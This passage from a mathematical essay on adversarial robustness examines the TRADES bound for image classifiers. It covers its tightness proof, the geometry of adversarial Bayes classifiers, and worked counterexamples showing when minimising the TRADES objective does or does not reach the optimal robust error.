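A positive input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so it cannot change the sign of their difference. Both optima and the floor are then 0. The separation assumption is stronger than necessary, since it rules out the noisy clusters, where both labels occur at the same inputs.

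"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic". But its theorem is about the full distribution, while its measurements come from finite samples. The paper acknowledges this and adds that images from different classes may lie close together in the full distribution but be too rare to appear in the test sets.

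In high dimensions, a sample can look separated even when such cases are common. Suppose we add 3,071 coordinates of standard normal noise, unrelated to the label, to every input from the two Gaussians above, so that each input has as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5, the best threshold on the first coordinate is still 0 and the floor is still 0.150. But the probability that two inputs differ by at most 2ε = 1 in all the added coordinates is about 10⁻⁸⁷¹, so a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly look separated, although the two classes overlap everywhere. Large distances within a sample are therefore weak evidence against overlap, though this example does not show that image classes overlap, because photographs are much more regular than random noise.

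The same limitation affects exact calculations of the optimum on a dataset. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) treats the training examples as the whole distribution. It links a group of examples from different classes when the perturbation balls around them all share a point. A classifier, which may choose labels at random, gets example v right under attack with probability q_v, and these probabilities can add up to at most 1 within any linked group. Maximising the average q_v under these constraints is a linear program, and its solution gives the lowest possible robust error on that dataset.

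With more than two classes, the lowest robust error depends on how the balls overlap. Suppose there are three equally likely examples, each from a different class. If each pair of balls overlaps but the three have no point in common, the program sets every q_v to 1/2 and the lowest robust error is 1/2. If all three share a point, the q_v add up to at most 1 and the lowest error is 2/3. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the measured distances imply that no balls overlap until ε reaches 0.106, so the optimum at ε = 0.031 is 0. Dai and colleagues find that adversarially trained networks are much further from the optimum with many classes than with two.

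### Human labels and the 90% limit

Another argument for separation is based on human perception. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should satisfy a separation condition because a small perturbation does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. Its example is a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.1. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 is much larger, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74.

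The argument becomes less secure at that size. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes with the TRADES loss and up to 300 million synthetic images. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled this network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, which would limit people to about 90% as well.

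Neither result establishes that 90% is the best accuracy any classifier could reach under attack. If it were, the floor for CIFAR-10 would be close to 0.1, since accuracy on clean images is nearly 100%. The extrapolation describes one family of networks trained in one way. The human study shows that an attacked picture of a horse can look like a deer, but the floor depends on whether real pictures of deer lie close to the altered picture. If none do, a classifier can label it "horse" without making more mistakes on natural images. The study does weaken the argument from human perception, because that argument assumes people's labels stay the same throughout the perturbation ball.

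### Equal optima and the difficulty of learning

If the optima do coincide for image data, something else must explain why trained networks perform so much worse under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point to generalisation. Their most heavily regularised TRADES network classified about 91% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 49% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the test accuracy under attack to 52%.

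Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that a shortage of data alone can cause such a failure. For a training set of size n, they use inputs with d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. All but the last are random signs, and a fixed function of these signs determines the label. The last coordinate equals the label times a small number δ.

A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can set that coordinate to 0. A classifier that applies the correct function to the signs of the other coordinates is perfectly accurate even under attack, as long as perturbations are smaller than 1. The optimal natural error and the optimal robust error are therefore both 0. But the function could be any of 2^(2^(d−1)), and the training data show its value only at the sign patterns they contain. A learner that cannot rely on the last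 coordinate has to guess the value at every other pattern.

For n = 50,000, d is 23, and the training data cover at most about 1.2% of the patterns. Any learning algorithm's robust error, averaged over all possible functions, is at least 0.49. The right-hand side of the TRADES theorem therefore also averages at least 0.49, even though the floor is 0. A large bound does not show whether the problem lies in the distribution, the training method or the amount of data.

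### Robust error as natural error plus a perimeter

When the classes do overlap, the size of the floor depends on how much data lies near the decision boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, express this geometrically. Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier labels +1. They prove

R_rob(A) = R_nat(A) + ε Per_ε(A),

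where ε Per_ε(A) is the sum of two probabilities:

- the probability that X is a negative example outside A but less than ε away from A;
- the probability that X is a positive example inside A but less than ε away from the complement of A.

These are the correctly labelled examples that an attacker can push across the boundary, so ε Per_ε(A) is the boundary error, except that Bungert and colleagues use open balls, in which every perturbation is strictly smaller than ε. Dividing the boundary error by ε gives a kind of perimeter, because the amount of data in a thin strip along the boundary is roughly proportional to the strip's width. The perimeter is "nonlocal" because it depends on a strip of positive width, and it gives more weight to parts of the boundary with more data.

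An adversarial Bayes classifier therefore minimises natural error plus ε times a perimeter. This gives a simple estimate of the floor. If A is any Bayes classifier, its robust error is R*_nat + ε Per_ε(A), and R*_rob can be no larger, so

R*_rob − R*_nat ≤ ε Per_ε(A).

For the two Gaussians, this holds with equality. As ε shrinks, the perimeter tends to the density of the data at the threshold, about 0.242. The floor is 0.025 at ε = 0.1 and 0.0024 at ε = 0.01, close to 0.242ε in both cases.

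The striped distribution behaves differently because Zhang and colleagues make the stripes exactly ε wide. A smaller ε means more stripes and more boundary, so the floor stays at 1/2. If the stripes have a fixed width, the floor shrinks with ε. With ten stripes of width 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes classifier has nine boundaries. Data of probability 0.02 lies within ε of each boundary, where an attack can push it across, so the classifier's robust error is 0.18. No classifier does better, as we can show by pairing negative and positive inputs 0.02 apart across each boundary, as with the original stripes. At ε = 0.001, the floor is 0.018.

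### A convex problem and a random threshold

Bungert and colleagues also replace the search over sets A with a convex problem over functions u that take values between 0 and 1. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the problem minimizes the expected worst-case value of |u(X′) − Y|. It is exact in the sense that thresholding any solution u at a suitable level gives an adversarial Bayes classifier.

This objective is half the direct adversarial surrogate with the hinge loss, for scores f = 2u − 1 between −1 and 1. Writing each loss as an integral over thresholds gives

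A_φ(f) = ∫₋₁¹ R_rob(f ≥ t) dt,

where R_rob(f ≥ t) is the robust error of the classifier that predicts +1 when f(x) ≥ t. Hence A*_φ = 2R*_rob, and the excess hinge risk is twice the average excess robust error over all thresholds between −1 and 1. If one draws the threshold at random from that interval, the expected excess robust error is half the excess surrogate risk. This holds for every distribution, and it refers to the adversarial optimum.

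The formula also explains why the hinge loss fails on the fair-coin ball. The function f_n gives two scores, −1/n and 1/n. Any threshold between them has a robust error of 1, and any other threshold has the optimal 1/2. As n grows, the thresholds between them make up a shrinking share of the interval that approaches zero, so the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. But the usual threshold, zero, always lies between the two scores, so the robust error at that threshold stays at 1.

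The argument needs a loss that is linear in the score, so it does not extend to the TRADES penalty, which multiplies two scores.

### How far apart the optimal classifiers are

The Gaussian example shows that the optimal errors can differ even when the optimal classifiers are the same. The adversarial Bayes classifier may also move away from the natural one as ε grows. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bungert and Stinson prove that when there are several natural Bayes classifiers, the adversarial one approaches one with the smallest perimeter as ε tends to zero, under certain conditions.

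Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, add rates for the case of a single Bayes classifier. Let A₀ be the set that the Bayes classifier labels +1, and A_ε the corresponding set for any adversarial Bayes classifier. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the two, which is the farthest that a point of either set lies from the other set, within a bounded region. For ε up to 1, this distance is at most

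- C√ε if the boundary of A₀ may have corners but is locally the graph of a Lipschitz function;
- Cε if the boundary is also smooth, in a sense that depends on the norm.

The constants depend on the distribution, the norm and the region. An earlier result by Morris and Murray gave a rate of ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, which, when d is large, hardly shrinks as ε decreases.

Their informal argument for the smooth case extends the one-dimensional condition p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε) to higher dimensions, where both sides also contain factors for the curvature of the boundary. The boundary of A_ε cannot curve inwards sharply at the point farthest outside A₀, so the condition forces the ratio of positive to negative density there to be at least 1 − Cε. But outside A₀ negative examples are more common, and the ratio falls at least in proportion to the distance from A₀, so that distance can be at most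 a multiple of ε. The full proof, which does not assume that A_ε has a smooth boundary, shows that if A_ε reached too far, cutting a ball out of it would lower the robust error.

A corner explains the slower rate. If A₀ is a region of the plane with a right-angled corner, rounding the corner off at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the robust error by about εr. It also mislabels a region with area proportional to r², where the two densities differ by at most a multiple of r, so it adds error proportional to r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. Morris and colleagues present this as a heuristic calculation, which suggests that the √ε rate cannot be improved.

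These rates for the position of the decision boundary also help explain what the floor consists of. In the smooth case, A_ε mislabels a strip whose width is at most of order ε. The densities are equal on the Bayes boundary and differ by at most a multiple of ε within the strip, so the additional natural error in a bounded region is of order ε². The boundary error is of order ε, so it makes up nearly all of the floor when ε is small.

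For example, if 70% of the examples from the two Gaussians are negative and ε = 0.1, the natural threshold is 0.424 and the adversarial one is 0.471. Using the adversarial threshold instead of the natural one raises the natural error by only 0.0002, while the floor is 0.021. An adversarial Bayes classifier can thus be almost as accurate on clean data as the Bayes classifier, even though its robust error is well above R*_nat.

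The rates are hard to apply to images. In the smooth case, the constant C grows in proportion to the dimension. For CIFAR-10, the product of dimension and ε is about 96, while two images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel value, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

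Their assumptions also exclude the case in which the TRADES bound can reach zero. Both densities must be continuous, and Lipschitz near the Bayes boundary. The difference between the densities must grow at least linearly with distance from that boundary. The total density must be positive everywhere, which rules out any empty gap between the classes. If the Bayes classifier uses both labels, some data must lie within ε of its boundary, so R*_rob is strictly greater than R*_nat for every ε > 0.

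## How tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues call their result "the tightest possible upper bound uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors" in the abstract of the TRADES paper. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey of defences, repeats the claim without qualification. The claim rests on Theorem 3.2, which constructs cases where the two sides of the bound are almost equal.

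### Theorem 3.2 and its proof

Write P for the boundary penalty, E max φ(f(X′)f(X)/λ). Suppose φ is nonnegative and calibrated and tends to zero for large arguments, and the input space has at least two points. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every θ between 0 and 1 and every ξ > 0, there are a distribution, a function f and a λ > 0 such that R_rob(f) − R*_nat = θ and

ψ(θ − P) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ ≤ ψ(θ − P) + ξ.

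The left inequality rearranges the upper bound of Theorem 3.1. The right inequality is new, and it puts the excess surrogate risk within ξ of the smallest value that the upper bound allows. The proof constructs such a case in four steps.

1. Choose γ, α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1 so that γα₁ + (1 − γ)α₂ = θ and γψ̃(α₁) + (1 − γ)ψ̃(α₂) is within ξ/3 of ψ(θ). Such numbers exist by the definition of ψ.
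2. Give one input, x₁, probability γ and another, x₂, probability 1 − γ. Set η(x₁) = (1 + α₁)/2 and η(x₂) = (1 + α₂)/2, so that always answering +1 is optimal without an attacker.
3. Let f be negative everywhere. At x₁ and x₂, choose scores whose conditional surrogate risk is within ξ/3 of H⁻, the lowest value possible with the wrong sign. The excess surrogate risk is then at most ψ(θ) + 2ξ/3.
4. Send λ towards 0. The product of two negative scores is positive, so f(X′)f(X)/λ grows without limit and P tends to zero. Since ψ is continuous, ψ(θ) is at most ψ(θ − P) + ξ/3 once P is small enough.

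The classifier answers −1 everywhere, so its excess error is α₁ at x₁ and α₂ at x₂, which averages to θ.

For a convex loss, ψ̃ is already convex and a single input is enough. With the hinge loss, η = 0.8, a constant score of −0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the robust error is 0.8 and the natural optimum is 0.2, so the left-hand side of Theorem 3.1 is 0.6. The excess hinge risk is 0.606 and the penalty is 0, so the right-hand side is 0.606. Raising λ to 1 would make the penalty almost 1 and the right-hand side about 1.606.

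The second input matters only when ψ̃ is not convex. One loss described by Bartlett and colleagues has ψ̃(θ) = min{4θ, (5θ + 1)/2}, which gives ψ(θ) = 3θ. A single input with θ = 0.5 has an excess surrogate risk of at least 1.75, but ψ(0.5) is only 1.5. Mixing two equally likely inputs, one with a coin-toss label and one with a certain label, lowers the excess to 1.5.

### No boundary error in the construction

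The classifier in this proof gives every input the same label, so an attacker cannot change any prediction and the boundary error is 0. All of θ is excess natural error. Theorem 3.2 therefore shows that ψ⁻¹ is the best possible conversion for the first term of the bound. It does not test the boundary penalty when the boundary error is positive.

The same proof would work if the penalty were a thousand times larger, because a thousand times P also tends to zero with λ. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that the second term is tight.

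Bartlett and colleagues had already shown in 2006, for the case without an attacker, that the first term is tight. Their proof uses the same two inputs and weights as the 2019 TRADES proof, which differs mainly in requiring strictly negative scores. The 2006 proof allows scores of zero, but in the TRADES bound a zero score would make the product f(X′)f(X) zero and keep the penalty at φ(0) or more, however small λ is.

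### A match with positive boundary error

A short calculation covers the missing case for the hinge loss. Suppose every label is +1, λ = 0.0001, and the inputs fall into three groups that lie far apart.

| Share of inputs | Score at the input | Lowest score within ε | Clean hinge loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | −0.000001 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

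The natural error is 0.10, the boundary error is 0.05 and the natural optimum is 0, so the left-hand side is 0.15. The right-hand side is 0.101 + 0.0505 = 0.1515. Other shares work as well, and scores closer to zero, with a suitably smaller λ, make the gap between the two sides arbitrarily small.

For the hinge loss, the claim that the bound is tight can be defended as a statement about the worst case. No smaller bound computed only from the excess surrogate risk and the boundary penalty can hold for every distribution, every function and every λ. The bound may still be far from the robust error of a particular trained classifier.

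The match also depends on a very small λ. At λ = 1, with noiseless labels and the hinge loss, every clean mistake adds at least 2 to the right-hand side, because a wrong score of −s has a clean loss of 1 + s and a penalty of at least max{1 − s², 0}. For λ below 1, the minimum is 1 + √λ.

The tightness claim also depends on the bound being "uniform over all probability distributions." For the exponential loss, an excess surrogate risk of 0.0002 limits the excess natural error to 0.020. The worst case has η = 0.51 everywhere, so the labels are nearly coin tosses. If η is never between 1/4 and 3/4, Frank's 2025 bound for the case without an attacker lowers the limit to about 0.0015. Bartlett and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers data where labels close to a coin toss are rare.

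A bound can be the best possible function of its inputs and still be larger than a bound that uses other quantities. The direct adversarial surrogate, for example, is sometimes smaller than the TRADES bound. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) claims a tighter bound than TRADES. But the formula it gives for TRADES, max ℓ(f(X′), Y), is the loss of standard adversarial training, so its comparison does not concern the boundary penalty. *THAT* (2021) makes the sounder objection that the tightness result applies only to binary classification.

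### Where the slack comes from

The gap between the boundary penalty and the boundary error has an exact breakdown. Let F again be the flip region, where an attacker can change the label. If φ is at least 1 on non-positive arguments, P equals R_bdy(f) plus three nonnegative amounts:

- the probability that X lies in F and f already mislabels it;
- the average over F of the amount by which the worst penalty exceeds 1, counting inputs outside F as 0;
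- the average penalty outside F, counting inputs inside F as 0.

The first amount is the double counting introduced when the label Y dropped out of the proof of Theorem 3.1. ARoW, the reweighted penalty of Yang and colleagues, starts from an inequality that removes this double counting for two classes. The second arises because a surrogate loss keeps rising as the product of the scores becomes more negative, while the error it replaces never exceeds 1. The third is the penalty on small scores at inputs that no attack can flip. In the earlier five-point example, the three amounts are 0.04, 0.05 and 0, which add up to the difference between the penalty of 0.25 and the boundary error of 0.16.

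The parameter λ shifts slack between the last two. Suppose every score is 1 or −1, and an attacker can flip the scores of 5% of the inputs but cannot affect the others. With the hinge loss, the penalty is 1 + 1/λ for each input that can flip and max{1 − 1/λ, 0} for each safe input.

| λ | Penalty per flip | Penalty per safe input | Boundary penalty P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
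| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The true probability of a flip is 0.05 in every row. The smallest penalty, at λ = 1, is 0.10, twice that probability. The penalty is 0.55 at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 2. At λ = 0.1 the flips are penalized too heavily, and at λ = 2 most of the penalty comes from inputs that do not flip. The proof of Theorem 3.2 sends λ to 0, which would make the penalty here grow without limit. This works in the proof only because the classifier there has no flips.

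Other losses do worse in this example. If q is the probability of a flip, the penalty is

P = (1 − q)φ(1/λ) + qφ(−1/λ),

which is the conditional surrogate risk C_η from the theory without an attacker, with η = 1 − q and a score of 1/λ. Its lowest value over λ is therefore H(1 − q). For q = 0.05 this is 0.10 for the hinge loss, 0.19 for the truncated quadratic, 0.29 for the logistic and 0.44 for the exponential. Even with the best possible λ, the exponential penalty is almost nine times the probability it bounds.

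These figures depend on the attacker reaching a score of −1. In the earlier match, the lowest reachable score was just below zero, so the loss for a flip was barely more than 1.

### The check on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound numerically. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the MNIST digits 1 and 3, using the margin form of TRADES with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. For four values of λ, they estimated both sides of Theorem 3.1 on the test images. They report the robust accuracy and the difference between the two sides. The other columns are calculated from these two values.

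| λ | Left-hand side (robust error) | Difference | Right-hand side | Right divided by left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0067 | 0.0124 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0068 | 0.0131 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0059 | 0.0125 | 1.9 |

The bound is about twice the robust error. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences between the two as very small and take them as evidence of tightness. The differences are small in absolute terms, but so is the robust error, because the task is easy and the network is more than 99.3% accurate under attack. A bound of about 1.3% is still a useful guarantee for a classifier this accurate. But if the bound were also twice the robust error on a harder problem, a robust error of 40% would give a bound of 80%.

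The experiment tests the part of the bound that Theorem 3.2 leaves out. The clean hinge risk was between 0.0003 and 0.0007, so the boundary penalty made up at least about 95% of the right-hand side. The natural error cannot exceed the hinge risk, so most of the robust error was boundary error, and the penalty was roughly twice the boundary error. Double counting can explain very little of the slack, because the network made almost no mistakes on clean images. Nearly all of it must come from flips penalized by more than 1 and from safe images with small scores, but the published figures do not separate the two.

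In the check, Zhang and colleagues estimated both R*_nat and R*_φ as 0 because an ordinary network had no errors and no hinge loss on the test images. The true R*_nat could be slightly higher. If it were r, the optimal hinge risk would be 2r, so the left-hand side would fall by r and the right-hand side by 2r. This would shrink the difference between the two sides, but if their ratio were two, it would stay two.

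The attack is the other approximation. Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst perturbation with 20 gradient steps, and any flip that this search missed is absent from both sides of the bound. A search like this can miss many flips. The project's code page lists later attacks on their network for all ten digits, which they trained for a larger perturbation of ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.60% under their own 1,000-step attack but 92.46% under the strongest attack that others submitted, so its robust error was at least 7.5% rather than 4.4%. The two-digit network faces a much smaller perturbation and may have fewer missed flips, but its measured error is near 0.6%, so even a few would change the figures noticeably.

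## Whether minimising the TRADES objective reaches the adversarial Bayes classifier

The TRADES theorem bounds the robust error of every function f. It does not follow that the function with the smallest bound also has the smallest robust error. Write the margin form of the objective as

T(f) = R_φ(f) + P(f),

where P(f) = E max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ) is the boundary penalty, and let T* be the infimum of T over all measurable functions. The objective is adversarially consistent for a distribution if R_rob(f_n) tends to R*_rob whenever T(f_n) tends to T*. Direct calculation settles this for several small distributions, and the answer depends on the loss, on λ and on the data.

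### A sufficient condition

Suppose φ is calibrated and at least 1 on non-positive arguments, as the theorem needs. Since the penalty is nonnegative, T* is at least R*_φ. If the two are equal, every minimising sequence satisfies

[R_φ(f_n) − R*_φ] + P(f_n) → 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both tend to zero. Theorem 3.1 then gives

R_rob(f_n) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f_n) − R*_φ) + P(f_n) → 0.

The robust error R_rob(f_n) therefore converges to the natural optimum R*_nat. Since R*_rob lies between R*_nat and every R_rob(f_n), the two optima are equal, and the objective is adversarially consistent for this distribution.

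The condition holds for every λ if the labels are noiseless, the classes lie more than 2ε apart and φ tends to zero for large arguments. Scores of n on one side of the gap and −n on the other then drive both terms to zero as n grows. The condition is more restrictive when labels are noisy. For the two separated clusters whose labels are positive with probability 1/4 and 3/4, the hinge risk is lowest only at scores of −1 and 1. The penalty there is max{1 − 1/λ, 0}, so the condition holds only for λ ≤ 1. With the exponential loss, the best scores are finite and the penalty there is positive for every λ, so the condition never holds.

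TRADES can succeed even when the condition fails. Leaving X unchanged is one of the attacker's options, so for every f

T(f) ≥ E[C_η(f(X)) + φ(f(X)²/λ)].

A constant score on each of the separated clusters minimises the right-hand side. If φ is convex, calibrated and non-increasing, that score has the sign of the likelier label. A wrong label, or one that an attacker can change, makes the right-hand side strictly larger. Minimising sequences therefore reach the adversarial optimum for every λ, although T* may exceed R*_φ.

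*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for the 0-1 loss. The objective is R_nat(f) + w·R_bdy(f), where a larger w puts more emphasis on robustness. If some Bayes classifier keeps the same label throughout almost every perturbation ball, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier. Otherwise, the minimisers stop being Bayes classifiers once w is large enough.

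They tested this on 100,000 points from two squares, where the likelier label was correct 70% of the time. The squares were far enough apart for ε up to 1. The best linear classifier kept the optimal natural error of 0.3 for ε up to 1. For larger ε, its natural error could rise above 0.3 if w was large.

Suggala and colleagues also prove a version for the logistic loss, but it does not apply to the TRADES penalty. Their penalty is the increase in the loss against the true label, so with w = 1 their objective is the direct adversarial surrogate. The TRADES penalty does not use the label.

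### A different weight, a different optimum

The sum R_nat(f) + w·R_bdy(f) equals the robust error only when w = 1. Any other weight can move the minimiser away from the adversarial Bayes classifier, even without a surrogate loss.

For the two Gaussians with 70% negative examples and ε = 0.1, the adversarial threshold of 0.471 has a robust error of 0.160. With w = 6, the threshold that minimises the objective is about 0.733. It lowers the boundary error but misclassifies more positive examples, and the robust error rises to 0.166.

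A designer who uses λ to favour one kind of error over the other is aiming for something other than R*_rob, so we should not expect every value of λ to lead to the adversarial Bayes classifier. With a surrogate loss, it is also unclear which λ, if any, weights the two errors equally.

### The striped distribution

Zhang and colleagues claim that lowering λ from infinity to zero moves the solution on the stripes from the Bayes classifier to the always-positive one. We can check this claim with the hinge loss. As before, the stripes come in complete pairs.

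Give the Bayes classifier scores of s and −s. Almost every input has an opposite stripe within reach, so

T = max{1 − s, 0} + 1 + s²/λ.

For λ ≤ 2 the best choice is s = λ/2, which gives 2 − λ/4. For larger λ it is s = 1, which gives 1 + 1/λ.

If the always-positive classifier gives every input the score t, then

T = ½max{1 − t, 0} + ½(1 + t) + max{1 − t²/λ, 0}.

Its lowest value is 1 for λ ≤ 1. Between λ = 1 and λ ≈ 7.46, the best score is √λ and the lowest value is (1 + √λ)/2. Above that range, the best score is 1 and the lowest value is 2 − 1/λ.

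| λ | Bayes classifier, scores ±s | Always positive, one score | Always positive, two scores (infimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.207 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.366 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 1.618 | 1.000 |

The second and third columns are equal when √λ/2 = 1/2 + 1/λ, at λ ≈ 2.88. Above this value, the classifier with robust error 1 has a lower objective than the one with robust error 1/2. This value lies within the range from 2 to 5 that Zhang and colleagues used with the hinge loss on handwritten digits.

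This comparison covers only two candidates, each with scores of a single size, and does not find the global minimiser. The last column shows why that matters. Let the classifier stay positive everywhere, but give the negative stripes a tiny score a and the positive stripes a huge score λ/a. The positive inputs then have no loss and no penalty. The negative inputs have a loss of 1 + a and a penalty of 1 − a²/λ. The objective is

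T = ½(1 + a) + ½(1 − a²/λ),

which tends to 1 as a shrinks. At λ = 5 and a = 0.01 it is about 1.005, well below the 1.200 of the Bayes classifier.

When λ ≥ 1, no function makes T less than 1. This follows from pairing each negative input x with the positive input x + ε and adding up what each input contributes to T.

- A mislabelled input with a score of size a costs at least 1 + a + max{1 − a²/λ, 0}, which is never below 2.
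- If both inputs in a pair get the same label, one of them is mislabelled, so their average cost is at least 1. If an attacker can also change the label of the other one, the average is at least 1.5.
- If the two labels differ, an attacker can change both. The average cost is then at least 1.5 or 1 + 1/λ, whichever is smaller.

An attacker can cause a mistake on both inputs of a pair only in the more expensive cases, which cost at least min{1/2, 1/λ} above the minimum. Therefore

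R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ max{1, λ/2} · (T(f) − T*).

So with the hinge loss, TRADES is adversarially consistent on the stripes for every λ ≥ 1, and a similar argument covers smaller λ. The direct hinge surrogate is not consistent on the stripes.

Zhang and colleagues' description of the limit λ → ∞ is therefore wrong for this loss if f can be any measurable function, but it is right if the scores are bounded. If scores are at most 10 in absolute value, the Bayes labelling has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 4.7. If the bound is 100, λ must exceed about 14.2. A trained network cannot produce arbitrarily large scores, so the bounded case is closer to practice.

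### Noisy stripes

Huge scores on the stripes avoid a large loss only because every label there is certain. Suppose instead that each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The always-positive classifier still has robust error 1/2, which remains optimal. Assigning the more likely label to each stripe still gives robust error 1.

Let λ = 5 and use the hinge loss again. Scores of ±1 that follow the stripes have a clean loss of 0.2 and a penalty of 1.2, so T = 1.4. If a function gives both inputs in a pair the same label, their average cost is at least 1.6. (The cost is piecewise smooth in the two scores, and checking the pieces shows that its lowest value occurs at scores of 1 and 5, or in the limit of scores 0 and 1.) Hence

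T(f) ≥ 1.4 + 0.2 · Pr[both inputs in the pair get the same label].

This probability tends to zero along any minimising sequence. The robust error tends to 1, although a constant classifier achieves 1/2. So the margin form of TRADES with the hinge loss is not adversarially consistent for every distribution, at least when λ = 5.

The same failure occurs for every λ above about 3.74. Below that value, constant labels give a lower objective value. With 1% label noise instead of 10%, the threshold is about 5.0.

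### The fair-coin ball

The functions f_n, with scores of −1/n at the centre and 1/n elsewhere, are a counterexample for every convex direct surrogate on the ball, because scores close to zero add no extra loss there. The TRADES penalty increases the loss for such scores, because f(X)² is then small too.

When every label is a fair coin flip, the earlier lower bound becomes

T(f) ≥ E g(f(X)), with g(s) = ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) + φ(s²/λ).

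The objective equals g(s) at the constant function s, so T* is the infimum of g. Along the sequence f_n, the objective tends to 2φ(0) = g(0), so the f_n are a minimising sequence if and only if no score s has g(s) < g(0).

For the hinge loss, small scores leave the clean loss at 1 and lower the penalty, since

g(s) = 2 − s²/λ

when |s| is at most 1 and at most √λ. This is below g(0) = 2 for every nonzero s in that range, so the counterexample fails for every λ.

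For the base-2 logistic loss,

g(s) = 1 + log₂ cosh(s/2) + log₂(1 + exp(−s²/λ)).

Near s = 0, this is approximately 2 + (s²/ln 2)(1/8 − 1/(2λ)). For λ < 4 the second bracket is negative, so a small nonzero constant score gives a lower value than a score of zero, and the counterexample fails again.

At λ = 4, put v = s/2. The claim g(s) ≥ 2 is then equivalent to

cosh v ≥ 2/(1 + exp(−v²)) = 1 + tanh(v²/2),

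which is true because cosh v ≥ 1 + v²/2 ≥ 1 + tanh(v²/2). A larger λ only raises the penalty φ(s²/λ). So for every λ ≥ 4 the lowest value of g is g(0), the f_n are a minimising sequence, and TRADES with the logistic loss is not adversarially consistent on the ball.

For a smooth convex loss near zero, the clean loss grows by φ″(0)s²/2 and the penalty falls by |φ′(0)|s²/λ. The outcome depends on which change is larger, and they are equal at λ = 2|φ′(0)|/φ″(0). This value is 4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses. The counterexample works from λ = 2 upwards for these last two losses as well. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so it has no such limit.

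Whenever the f_n fail to minimise a convex, non-increasing φ, every sequence that does minimise the objective succeeds. At an input whose label an attacker can change, the clean loss averages at least φ(0) by convexity and the penalty is at least φ(0). Such an input therefore costs at least Δ = 2φ(0) − T* more than the minimum. It also raises the robust error at that input from 1/2 to 1. Hence

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ (T(f) − T*)/(2Δ).

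For the hinge loss, Δ is 1 at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 4 and 0.01 at λ = 100, where an objective within 0.001 of its minimum still allows an excess robust error of 0.05. For the logistic loss, Δ is about 0.48 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 3.

The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(α) also succeeds on the ball for every λ. Its clean losses on the two labels always average 1, so large constant scores bring T close to 1, while the loss terms at any input whose prediction can be flipped sum to at least 2. The direct surrogate fails on the ball with this loss, as it does with the convex losses.

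### Distributions where only the direct surrogate succeeds

The reverse also happens. Suppose the data lie in two short intervals, so close together that all inputs are within ε of one another. The first interval holds 45% of the inputs, with η = 0.1, and the second holds 55%, with η = 0.9. If a classifier assigns both labels within the data, an attacker can always move an input to a point with the wrong label, so the robust error is 1. Always answering +1 gives a robust error of 0.46, which is optimal.

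The direct hinge surrogate is adversarially consistent here. An optimal attack moves every input to the same point, where the label is positive with probability 0.54. Frank's noise condition therefore holds with m = 0.04, and Theorem 11 applies.

With the hinge loss and λ = 5, the TRADES objective T is lower for the other classifier. Scores of −1 on the first interval and 1 on the second give T = 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. Any function that predicts only one label on the data has T of at least 1.488, which the constant score √5 attains. Every minimising sequence must therefore eventually predict both labels, and its robust error is then 1. T is higher for a constant label because, at this λ, avoiding the penalty altogether requires scores of at least √5, and scores that large incur a large hinge loss wherever the labels disagree with them.

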